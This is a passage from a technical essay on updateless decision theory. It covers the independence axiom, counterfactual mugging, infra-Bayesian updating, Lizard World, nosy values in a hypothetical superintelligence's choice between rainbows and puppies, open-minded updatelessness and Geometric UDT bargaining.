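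How much dynamic consistency restricts preferences depends on the other conditions imposed with it. Combined with Hammond's conditions, it allows only expected utility preferences. Machina keeps dynamic consistency without restricting preferences, because he lets them depend on past risks. Some intermediate results require only that preferences satisfy "betweenness", meaning that a mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as each of them. People with Allais's preferences can satisfy betweenness, but the parent in Machina's example can't. The restrictions also depend on which decision trees are considered. An agent that judges plans by their worst result across several priors can keep both consequentialism and dynamic consistency in a particular tree if its set of priors suits the order in which the news arrives, but not in every tree.

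### Does paying Omega violate independence?

A commenter in Garrabrant's discussion thought counterfactual mugging was a counterexample to the axiom. Let P be paying $50, N be not paying, and M be a prize of $1 million if you would have paid and nothing otherwise. After tails you prefer N to P, but before the toss you prefer an even chance of P or M to an even chance of N or M, which has the form of a violation.

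But M isn't one fixed prize. Independence compares two lotteries that share the same alternative, and here the alternative changes with the choice.

| Result on heads | Pay on tails | Refuse on tails |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $499,975 | $500,000 |
| Nothing | −$25 | $0 |

In each row the alternative is fixed and refusing is better by $25, as independence requires for someone who prefers N to P. But Omega offers a choice between paying in the upper row and refusing in the lower one, rather than a choice within either row. Paying is then better, at $499,975 against $0. The commenter said much the same, that the value of M depends on the choice between P and N.

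An agent can pay Omega and still satisfy independence. It gives up consequentialism, because it counts a branch that it can no longer reach. Hammond's theorem doesn't cover this case, because his trees fix the consequence at the end of each branch, whereas Omega makes one consequence depend on a choice in another branch. An updateless agent that maximises a sum over branches will obey all of Hammond's conditions in ordinary trees and still pay Omega. *On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong post of March 2026, suggests that the most reflectively stable agents may be precisely those that violate independence, but this updateless agent satisfies independence and seems just as stable.

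This also gives an expected-utility maximiser a reply to Garrabrant. He argues that someone who refuses to forget the heads branch in the mugging shouldn't rely on forgetting it in Yudkowsky's argument. But in the mugging, the agent's choice changes the payoff on heads, and with the switch it doesn't. One can consistently hold that excluded branches matter only where one's choice affects them. This narrower rule is enough to extract both pennies from anyone with Allais's preferences who accepts it. The rule still needs support, because the parent's choice after the toss changes nothing in the branch where the other child won, yet that branch is the reason for not tossing again.

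### Carrying the excluded branches as a number

An agent whose value isn't a simple sum needs some way to act on excluded branches without working through its whole prior every time. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator who writes as Diffractor, has an update rule that does this. A belief in the theory is a set of pairs (*m*, *b*), where *m* assigns weights to worlds and *b* is a fixed amount of utility. The agent values a policy under each pair by the weighted sum of its utilities plus *b*, and judges the policy by the lowest of these values. After observing E, it sets the weights of the worlds outside E to zero in each pair, but first adds the expected utility of those worlds to *b*:

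new *b* = *b* + Σ *m*(*w*) × U(*w*, π), for worlds *w* outside E.

The rule also shifts and rescales the results, by amounts that are the same for every action and so don't affect the ranking.

A version of an urn problem by Daniel Ellsberg, which Bradley and Stefánsson also discuss, shows the effect. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or green in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and you can bet on "red or green" or on "black or green" for a prize worth 1. You judge bets by their worst case, so only the two extreme urns matter, the one with no black balls and the one with no green balls. "Black or green" wins with probability 2/3 in both. "Red or green" wins with probability only 1/3 if there are no green balls, so you plan to bet on "black or green".

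You then learn that the ball isn't green, and you may still choose between red and black. If you condition each prior in the ordinary way, red wins with probability 1 if the urn has no black balls and 1/3 if it has no green ones. In the same two cases, black wins with probability 0 and 2/3. The worst case is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so you abandon the plan. The infra-Bayesian rule adds what you would have won on green.

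| Bet | No black balls | No green balls | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 | 1/3 + 0 = 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 | 2/3 + 0 = 2/3 | 2/3 |

You stick to black. If a green ball would have won you nothing, the added terms would be zero, and the worst cases would be 1/3 for red and 0 for black. You would then bet on red, as you would have planned. So your choice after "not green" depends on what would have happened on green, which violates consequentialism.

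If you have only one prior, *b* is the same for both bets, so you can drop it and get ordinary conditioning. In separable problems like this one, then, the extra term matters only for agents with more than one prior. In counterfactual mugging, a fixed number isn't enough even with one prior, because the amount carried over from heads is $5,000 if you pay and $0 if you refuse.

Bradley and Stefánsson would object to sticking with black. They think the parent should abide by the result of the coin toss because a fair chance has lasting value, but they see no lasting gain from having planned a less ambiguous bet. News that the ball isn't green changes what you know about the chances, and they think keeping to the plan would ignore that news. So violating independence doesn't commit anyone to caring about every excluded branch.

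### How much of Garrabrant's claim survives

Yudkowsky regards Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, not the two pennies, as the real argument. If no other policy, and no random mixture of policies, does at least as well as a given policy in every world and better in some, then there are nonnegative weights on the worlds that give that policy the highest weighted sum of utilities. With Nesov's amounts, neither paying nor refusing is better in both worlds. If the weights add up to 1, paying has the higher sum when the weight on heads is above about 0.0099, and refusing does when it is below that.

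The theorem compares whole policies without requiring anyone to forget a branch, so Garrabrant's claim about "every" argument for utility is too strong if this theorem counts as one. But the theorem assumes that each policy has a utility in each world, and that within each world a random mixture of policies is worth the average of their utilities. It shows that an agent who accepts those utilities should weigh its worlds consistently. It gives no reason to have such utilities, and Garrabrant's claim still seems right about arguments for having them.

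The theorem is also weaker than it looks for an agent that chooses only once. Each of the couple's decisions maximises some weighted sum of Bob's and Alice's utilities. Choosing Boston over Atlanta requires Alice's weight to be less than 1.5 times Bob's, and choosing Atlanta as the fallback from California requires it to be more. The conflict appears only when we compare the two menus. One participant in the discussion pointed out that an updateless agent picks a single policy in a single situation, so it has no other decision to be consistent with. Garrabrant agreed, and said this makes it odd to define updateless decision theory by expected utility.

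When another participant described the theory as expected utility maximisation applied to policies, he agreed, and explained that he uses "updateless" more broadly, for any agent that doesn't condition on its observations and forget the other worlds. Such an agent could instead rank whole lotteries by a rule that violates independence, and follow the policy that leads to its favourite. On this account, an updateless agent that maximises expected utility isn't making a mistake, but it has to defend doing so as part of what it cares about. Machina's parent and Garrabrant's couple don't have to care about the same thing.

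## What it costs never to stop caring

An agent that never conditions keeps the weights it started with, and some of them may be bad. In a separable problem this does no damage, because the agent's actions don't affect the excluded worlds. In linked problems, a large weight on the wrong world can determine what the agent does in its own world.

### Worlds nothing like the agent's own

Demski's *In defense of open-minded UDT* describes Lizard World, where lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake. They greatly reward any agent whose policy is to act as an updateful agent would, except in how it responds to this reward. Suppose an agent gives Earth a weight of 0.99 and Lizard World a weight of 0.01, and that on Earth Omega offers Nesov's deal. Paying is worth 0.99 × $4,950 = $4,900.50. Refusing is worth 0.01 times the lizards' reward, so the agent does better by refusing if that reward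 is above $490,050. In that case it refuses Omega for its whole life on Earth, even though it has never seen Lizard World.

As with No-mega, the choice depends on someone the agent never meets. Experience can't correct the weights, because the lizards' weight stays at 0.01 however much the agent learns about Earth. Demski thinks this will be common. An agent needs a broad prior to learn which world it is in, and such a prior gives some weight to many strange worlds.

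One commenter replied that ordinary Bayesians have the same problem. Someone might start out nearly sure that God rewards people after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. Demski agrees, but thinks that an updateful agent has better ways to recover. Evidence can lower the probability of the apple hypothesis, a preference for simple hypotheses can keep it low from the start, and other people can correct the agent's estimates of what its actions are worth. He argues that none of these helps with Lizard World, because evidence and correction do not change the hypothesis's prior weight, and it may be too simple for a preference for simplicity to rule it out.

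Another commenter pointed out that lizards distort the agent's choices only if they outweigh "anti-lizards" who punish the same behaviour. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem, but he doubts that everything cancels. Unless someone designs the prior with this in mind, he expects that the agent will often respond more to other possibilities than to what it knows about its own branch.

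On the caring reading, the agent on Earth may not have made a mistake. If it really cares about Lizard World that much, it is getting what it wants. It goes wrong only if its weights weren't based on what it cares about, for instance because a programmer copied in a distribution that is good at prediction. Such a distribution can give small weights to many absurd worlds and still predict well, because evidence soon makes those weights irrelevant to prediction. That doesn't mean anyone would want to make sacrifices for those worlds.

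### Worlds that can't exist

Suppose caring about a hypothetical means that you would pay a penny today, unconditionally, to prevent your family from dying in it. For a digit of pi that nobody has computed, you would pay one penny to protect them in the case where it is even and another in the case where it is odd, though you know that one of the two cases is provably impossible. In this sense, you care about worlds that can't exist, at least while you don't know which ones they are.

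An agent that never stops caring about excluded worlds can still learn. A commenter on Demski's essay imagines two envelopes, one containing $100 and the other leading to a loss of $10,000. A long computation determines which is which. To an updateless agent that gives each possibility a weight of 0.5, opening an envelope at random is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10,000 = −$4,950, and abstaining is worth $0. If the agent has time to do the computation and open the right envelope, it gets $100 under either possibility. So it does the computation if it can and abstains if it can't, as any sensible person would.

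The agent must be able to consider computing as one of its options. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), a LessWrong post based largely on work with Paul Christiano, describes an algorithm that lacks this ability. Suppose a bet wins $3 if the billionth digit of pi is even and loses $1 if it is odd. An algorithm that cares equally about both cases and compares only "accept" and "refuse" will accept without checking, for an expected $1. Checking first and accepting only if the digit is even has an expected value of $1.50. The post's solution, which draws on a proposal by Dai, is to have the algorithm choose which program to run next, including one that checks the digit.

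The same algorithm pays in a counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. If the possible outcomes are weighted equally, a program that always pays is better than one that checks the digit and then refuses. The difficulty, as the post describes it, is that an agent that can't compute the digit should agree to pay, while one that finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1 should apparently refuse. But if the first agent had to write the second one's program, it would write one that pays. According to *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, another LessWrong post, this seems to force an AI to keep paying even when the answer looks as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

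Paying Omega is harder to defend when the bet is on a digit of pi than when it is on a coin. Dai's caring reading holds that all possible worlds are real, so the heads world is a place where things go well or badly for someone. A world where the digit is different isn't possible, so he doesn't count it as real. One reader of Demski's essay would pay however often Omega came back about the same coin, but would lean towards never paying for a digit of pi, partly because a different digit would be inconsistent with other observations. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* doubts that the problem is well defined. If the digit is odd, there may be no fact about what you would have done after verifying that it was even, because checking would have shown you that it was odd.

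An agent could keep its full concern for every physically possible world while updating completely on mathematics. It would then pay when the outcome depended on a coin toss, but refuse when it depended on a digit the agent had already computed. Its earlier self, which had not yet computed the digit, would have preferred it to pay in both cases.

### Values that reach into other worlds

An agent's own values can also link worlds. In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski imagines that people are about to build a superintelligent machine and have concluded that humans value either rainbows or puppies, with even odds. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and a universe full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Either universe is worth nothing if humans value the other. Within three seconds of being switched on, the machine will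 know which one humans value.

The machine has four policies. How good each one is depends on whether each possible human value counts only what the machine makes in the world where humans hold that value, or counts what it makes in both worlds equally.

| Policy | Own world only | Both worlds count fully |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what humans value | 95 | 95 |
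| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

In the middle column the problem is separable, and the updateless machine follows the evidence without ever conditioning. In the last column it is linked, since what the machine makes in one world affects how good the other is. Making rainbows in either world adds 0.5 × 100 = 50, and making puppies in either world adds 0.5 × 90 = 45. The machine should therefore make rainbows wherever it is, even though it still knows which world it is in. If humans in fact value puppies, they get nothing they want.

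Demski calls values of this kind "nosy neighbors", a name he credits to Diffractor. They don't have to be fully nosy for the machine to ignore the evidence. Suppose each value counts the other world at a fraction *s* of its own. Always making rainbows is then worth 50 + 50*s*, and following the evidence is still worth 95, so the machine ignores the evidence if *s* is above 0.9. This threshold is lower when the two values have more unequal stakes. If a universe of puppies were worth only 10, the machine would ignore the evidence whenever *s* was above 0.1.

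Demski argues that the value of one world can depend on events in another, because a world can contain good information about other worlds. Somebody in puppy-world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow-world, and mathematics contains a description of both. A person can also care about patterns in the Game of Life, a mathematical system of cells on a grid, without caring whether any computer ever runs them. Nosiness can arise from beliefs alone, if Omega is in puppy-world and creates or destroys puppies according to what the machine would have done in rainbow-world.

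Demski declines the simple fix of giving nosy values a weight of zero, because human values may well be nosy. Most people who oppose torture, for example, wouldn't make an exception for a world whose inhabitants approve of it. A commenter suggests telling the machine to match its behaviour to the values it observes locally, without trying to be right everywhere. The machine would then follow the evidence, but if humans do have nosy values, it would not serve all of their values.

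### Whether always making rainbows is a mistake

The LessWrong contributor cousin_it, who had supplied the version in which following the evidence wins, thinks that always making rainbows is correct in the nosy version. If neither value depends on which universe we are in, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. On this view, the machine seems wrong because the example leaves out people's desire to follow a good process for working out what to value, a process that a properly built machine would follow too.

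Demski replies that it depends on what the even odds represent. If humans simply care half about rainbows and half about puppies, he agrees that the machine should make rainbows. But if humans have one true value and don't know which, he thinks that filling the universe with rainbows risks an avoidable catastrophe. cousin_it points out that both candidates for the true value are still nosy, which seems to lead back to rainbows. Demski grants that the expected-utility argument for following the evidence assumes that values aren't nosy. He still defends following the evidence, arguing that we can know this is better by our true values, whatever they are. He compares this to a statistician who wants a method that is reliable whatever the true population is like.

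This defence is too strong if the alternative is always making rainbows. If the true value is rainbows, always making them is worth 200 and following the evidence is worth 100. If the true value is puppies, the two policies are worth 0 and 90. Following the evidence protects people who value puppies, but people who value rainbows get only half of what they could have had. Someone who trusts the even odds and is willing to average has no reason to accept that trade. It could appeal to someone who distrusts the odds, or who thinks that no possible version of themselves should end up with nothing.

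The disagreement also depends on whether an agent can be wrong about its own weights. In the comments, Demski says that in UDT probabilities feel more like a "caring measure", and that he treats uncertainty about values as uncertainty about the correct prior. If the weights are the agent's concern, then a half-and-half split fully describes what it cares about, and cousin_it is right. But if an agent can be unsure what it cares about, some of its weights are beliefs about its own concern, and conditioning those on evidence needn't make it stop caring about anything it actually cared about.

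In a 2024 essay, Demski reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Suppose we know exactly what humans want and only have to choose the prior for an updateless machine. We would naturally use our own prior. But if we had narrowed it down to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster by the standards of the other, we would want the machine to find out which was ours and discard the other. He adds that people are in the same position as this machine, because they are still working out which prior to endorse.

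### Learning late

Demski's 2024 essay contains two rules for combining updatelessness with learning. Under one of them, Eventual Learning, an agent at time *t* chooses its policy using the weights left after conditioning its prior on its first *f*(*t*) observations. The function *f*(*t*) can lag behind *t* but must grow without limit, so every observation eventually takes full effect.

Demski's test case is a counterfactual mugging that repeats every week forever. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks for another $100 each week because of that same toss. Had it landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 for every week in which it predicted that you would pay after tails. If utility is linear in money, an updateless agent pays every week. An agent that follows Eventual Learning with a lag of ten weeks learns of the toss in week 1 and pays through week 10. In week 11 it updates on the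 toss, its probability of heads drops to zero, and it never pays again, having lost $1,000.

The same agent does well with new coins. If Omega tosses one each week and asks for money straight away, the agent pays, because it uses weights from ten weeks earlier, which still give heads 0.5. An agent with partial concern keeps a fixed fraction of its concern for every excluded world, but this agent keeps all of it for ten weeks and then none. So it stops serving the lizards ten weeks after it has seen enough of Earth to exclude them.

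The rule doesn't remove dynamic inconsistency. In week 5 the agent still wants to pay forever but knows it will stop in week 11, so it has a reason to bind itself. One reader objects that Demski wants the benefits of both updating and not updating. An agent can update on some observations and not on others, but it must do one or the other for each observation, and it loses something either way. That seems right, and under Eventual Learning the choice depends on the age of the evidence. Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires the rule. He uses it mainly to show that an updateless agent can fail to learn.

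Learning-UDT doesn't change the agent's weights, but it restricts which weights the agent may start with. For every *n*, there must be a time after which all of the agent's decisions are best according to both Pₙ and P₀. An agent can therefore make sacrifices for an excluded world, but not indefinitely. The endless mugging with constant stakes breaks this condition, because P₀ always favours paying and the weights after the toss always favour refusing. A world of lizards who reward what the agent does on Earth for all time also breaks it, if the reward is large enough. An agent that meets the condition could still pay in muggings that end.

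Demski doesn't know whether any prior meets the condition and is still broad enough to learn about decision problems such as counterfactual mugging. He also imagines a critic objecting that reality may contain links that last forever, and that a prior without them is a delusion. This objection is weaker if a prior's weights measure how much an agent cares about each world, because they then aren't claims about what reality contains. But Learning-UDT then restricts what an agent may care about, and the wish to learn justifies that restriction only for someone who wants to act well in their own world more than in the others.

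### Adding worlds to an old prior

The prior can also be wrong because it leaves something out. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) study agents that become aware of possibilities they had never considered. Their example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare. A perfect predictor foresees Alice's policy and moves first. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash. A policy of always daring makes the predictor swerve, so she adopts it.

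The predictor then dares anyway, and it occurs to Alice for the first time that some predictors are "crazy" and dare whatever she does. A closed-minded agent would ignore this possibility and crash. An open-minded agent works out the weight *p* it should have given to crazy predictors at the outset and follows the policy that is best under the revised prior. Always daring has an expected value of −10*p* and swerving when the predictor dares has a value of −1, so Alice swerves if *p* is above 0.1.

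This differs from conditioning. If Alice settles on *p* = 0.05, always daring is worth −0.5 and she dares. A normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so if the predictor dares, it must be crazy, and Alice is certain to crash by daring. An agent that conditioned on the predictor daring would swerve. Alice dares because she still cares about the worlds where the predictor is normal and gives way.

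An open-minded agent therefore never stops caring about a possibility because of what it has observed. It handles every linked problem that ordinary updatelessness handles, but if it was aware of lizards from the start, it keeps serving them unless it comes to think it should have given them less weight. Open-mindedness also has no fixed rule for setting the new weights. A popular proposal is to keep the ratios between the old possibilities unchanged, but a new possibility can be relevant to how the old ones compare. The term "open-minded" comes from a similar proposal for agents that do condition. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* shows that this proposal loses the usual guarantee that an agent's beliefs will come to agree with the true hypothesis, and offers an alternative that preserves a version of that guarantee.

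Others can also exploit an open-minded agent. If Alice would swerve after discovering crazy predictors, a normal predictor can dare deliberately to make her think of them. She then gets −1, where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. She could avoid this by ignoring any discovery that would let others exploit her, but then she would crash into crazy predictors. Macé and colleagues show that no approach can always avoid both problems, and they prefer the version that risks exploitation. When a reader said that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value, they replied in the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness* that Alice gives up nothing when judged by the priors she now thinks she should have had.

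### Bargaining between hypotheses

*Geometric UDT* divides the prior into hypotheses and treats them as if they were parties to a negotiation. The fallback, if they can't agree, is the updateful policy, written π₀ here. For each hypothesis H, the gain from a policy π is

E(U | H, π) − E(U | H, π₀)

which is how much better π does than the fallback if H is true. The agent follows the policy with the largest product of gains. This is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard way of dividing the benefits of an agreement.

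In the nosy version of the rainbow problem, the fallback is to make whatever humans value. Any change that produces more rainbows produces fewer puppies, so one gain is positive, the other is negative, and their product is negative. The fallback scores zero, which is higher, so the machine follows the evidence.

The machine departs from the fallback when doing so is better under both hypotheses. Suppose each world also has a swamp. In rainbow-world, the machine can use the swamp to make rainbows worth 10 if humans value rainbows, or puppies worth 30 if they value puppies. In puppy-world, it can make puppies worth 10 or rainbows worth 30. Making puppies in rainbow-world and rainbows in puppy-world is worth 20 more under either hypothesis than the reverse, so the machine does that, though an updateful machine wouldn't.

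Geometric UDT never sets the weight of a hypothesis to zero, but it does change the weights. Its choice normally still maximises expected utility under some prior, as Wald's complete class theorem implies. In the rainbow problem, that prior gives rainbows about 0.47 and puppies about 0.53, so all four policies have equal expected utility. Demski calls such weights a "fair prior", in contrast to the agent's "honest prior" of 0.5 each. On the caring reading, the agent acts as if it cared slightly less about rainbows than it does, so that people who value puppies aren't left with nothing.

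Whether the agent pays Omega depends on how one divides the prior into hypotheses. If a single hypothesis covers both results of the coin toss, paying has an expected gain of $4,950, and the agent pays. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying gains $10,000 under one and loses $100 under the other, and the agent refuses. In the two-sided mugging, it pays under either division.

The fallback matters as much as the division. In the 2024 essay, Demski sketched a bargain over five muggings that all depend on one coin flip, for someone who starts with $500. The fallback was to have no money at all, so he multiplied the amounts the person would end up with on heads and on tails.

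| Payments | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

This person pays twice and then stops, which matches the common feeling that one payment is reasonable and a hundred are foolish. With the updateful fallback of 2025, the person already has $500 on both sides without an agreement, so every payment is a loss on tails and the person never pays.

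The formula also needs a restriction because, as a commenter noticed, the product of two losses is positive. In the version of the rainbow problem where each value concerns only its own world, making the opposite of what humans value loses 100 under one hypothesis and 90 under the other. The product is 9,000, compared with zero for following the evidence, so the formula as written selects the worst policy available. The fix is to allow only policies that do no worse than the fallback under any hypothesis.

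A pair of opposed hypotheses causes a more serious problem. Suppose the prior also includes one hypothesis on which humans love statues and another on which they hate them equally. The exchange of swamps has no effect on statues, so its gains are 20, 20, 0 and 0, and their product is zero. Doing nothing also scores zero, so the machine has no reason to make an exchange that helps two hypotheses and harms none. As a commenter pointed out, ignoring the opposed pair would be better for the others. But if every hypothesis in a very broad prior has an exact opposite, no policy can help one without harming another, and Demski expects this to happen often with machine learning. He suggests looking for a policy that is good for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes human values. An agent using this rule could ignore the concerns of any hypothesis outside the coalition, even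 without evidence against it.
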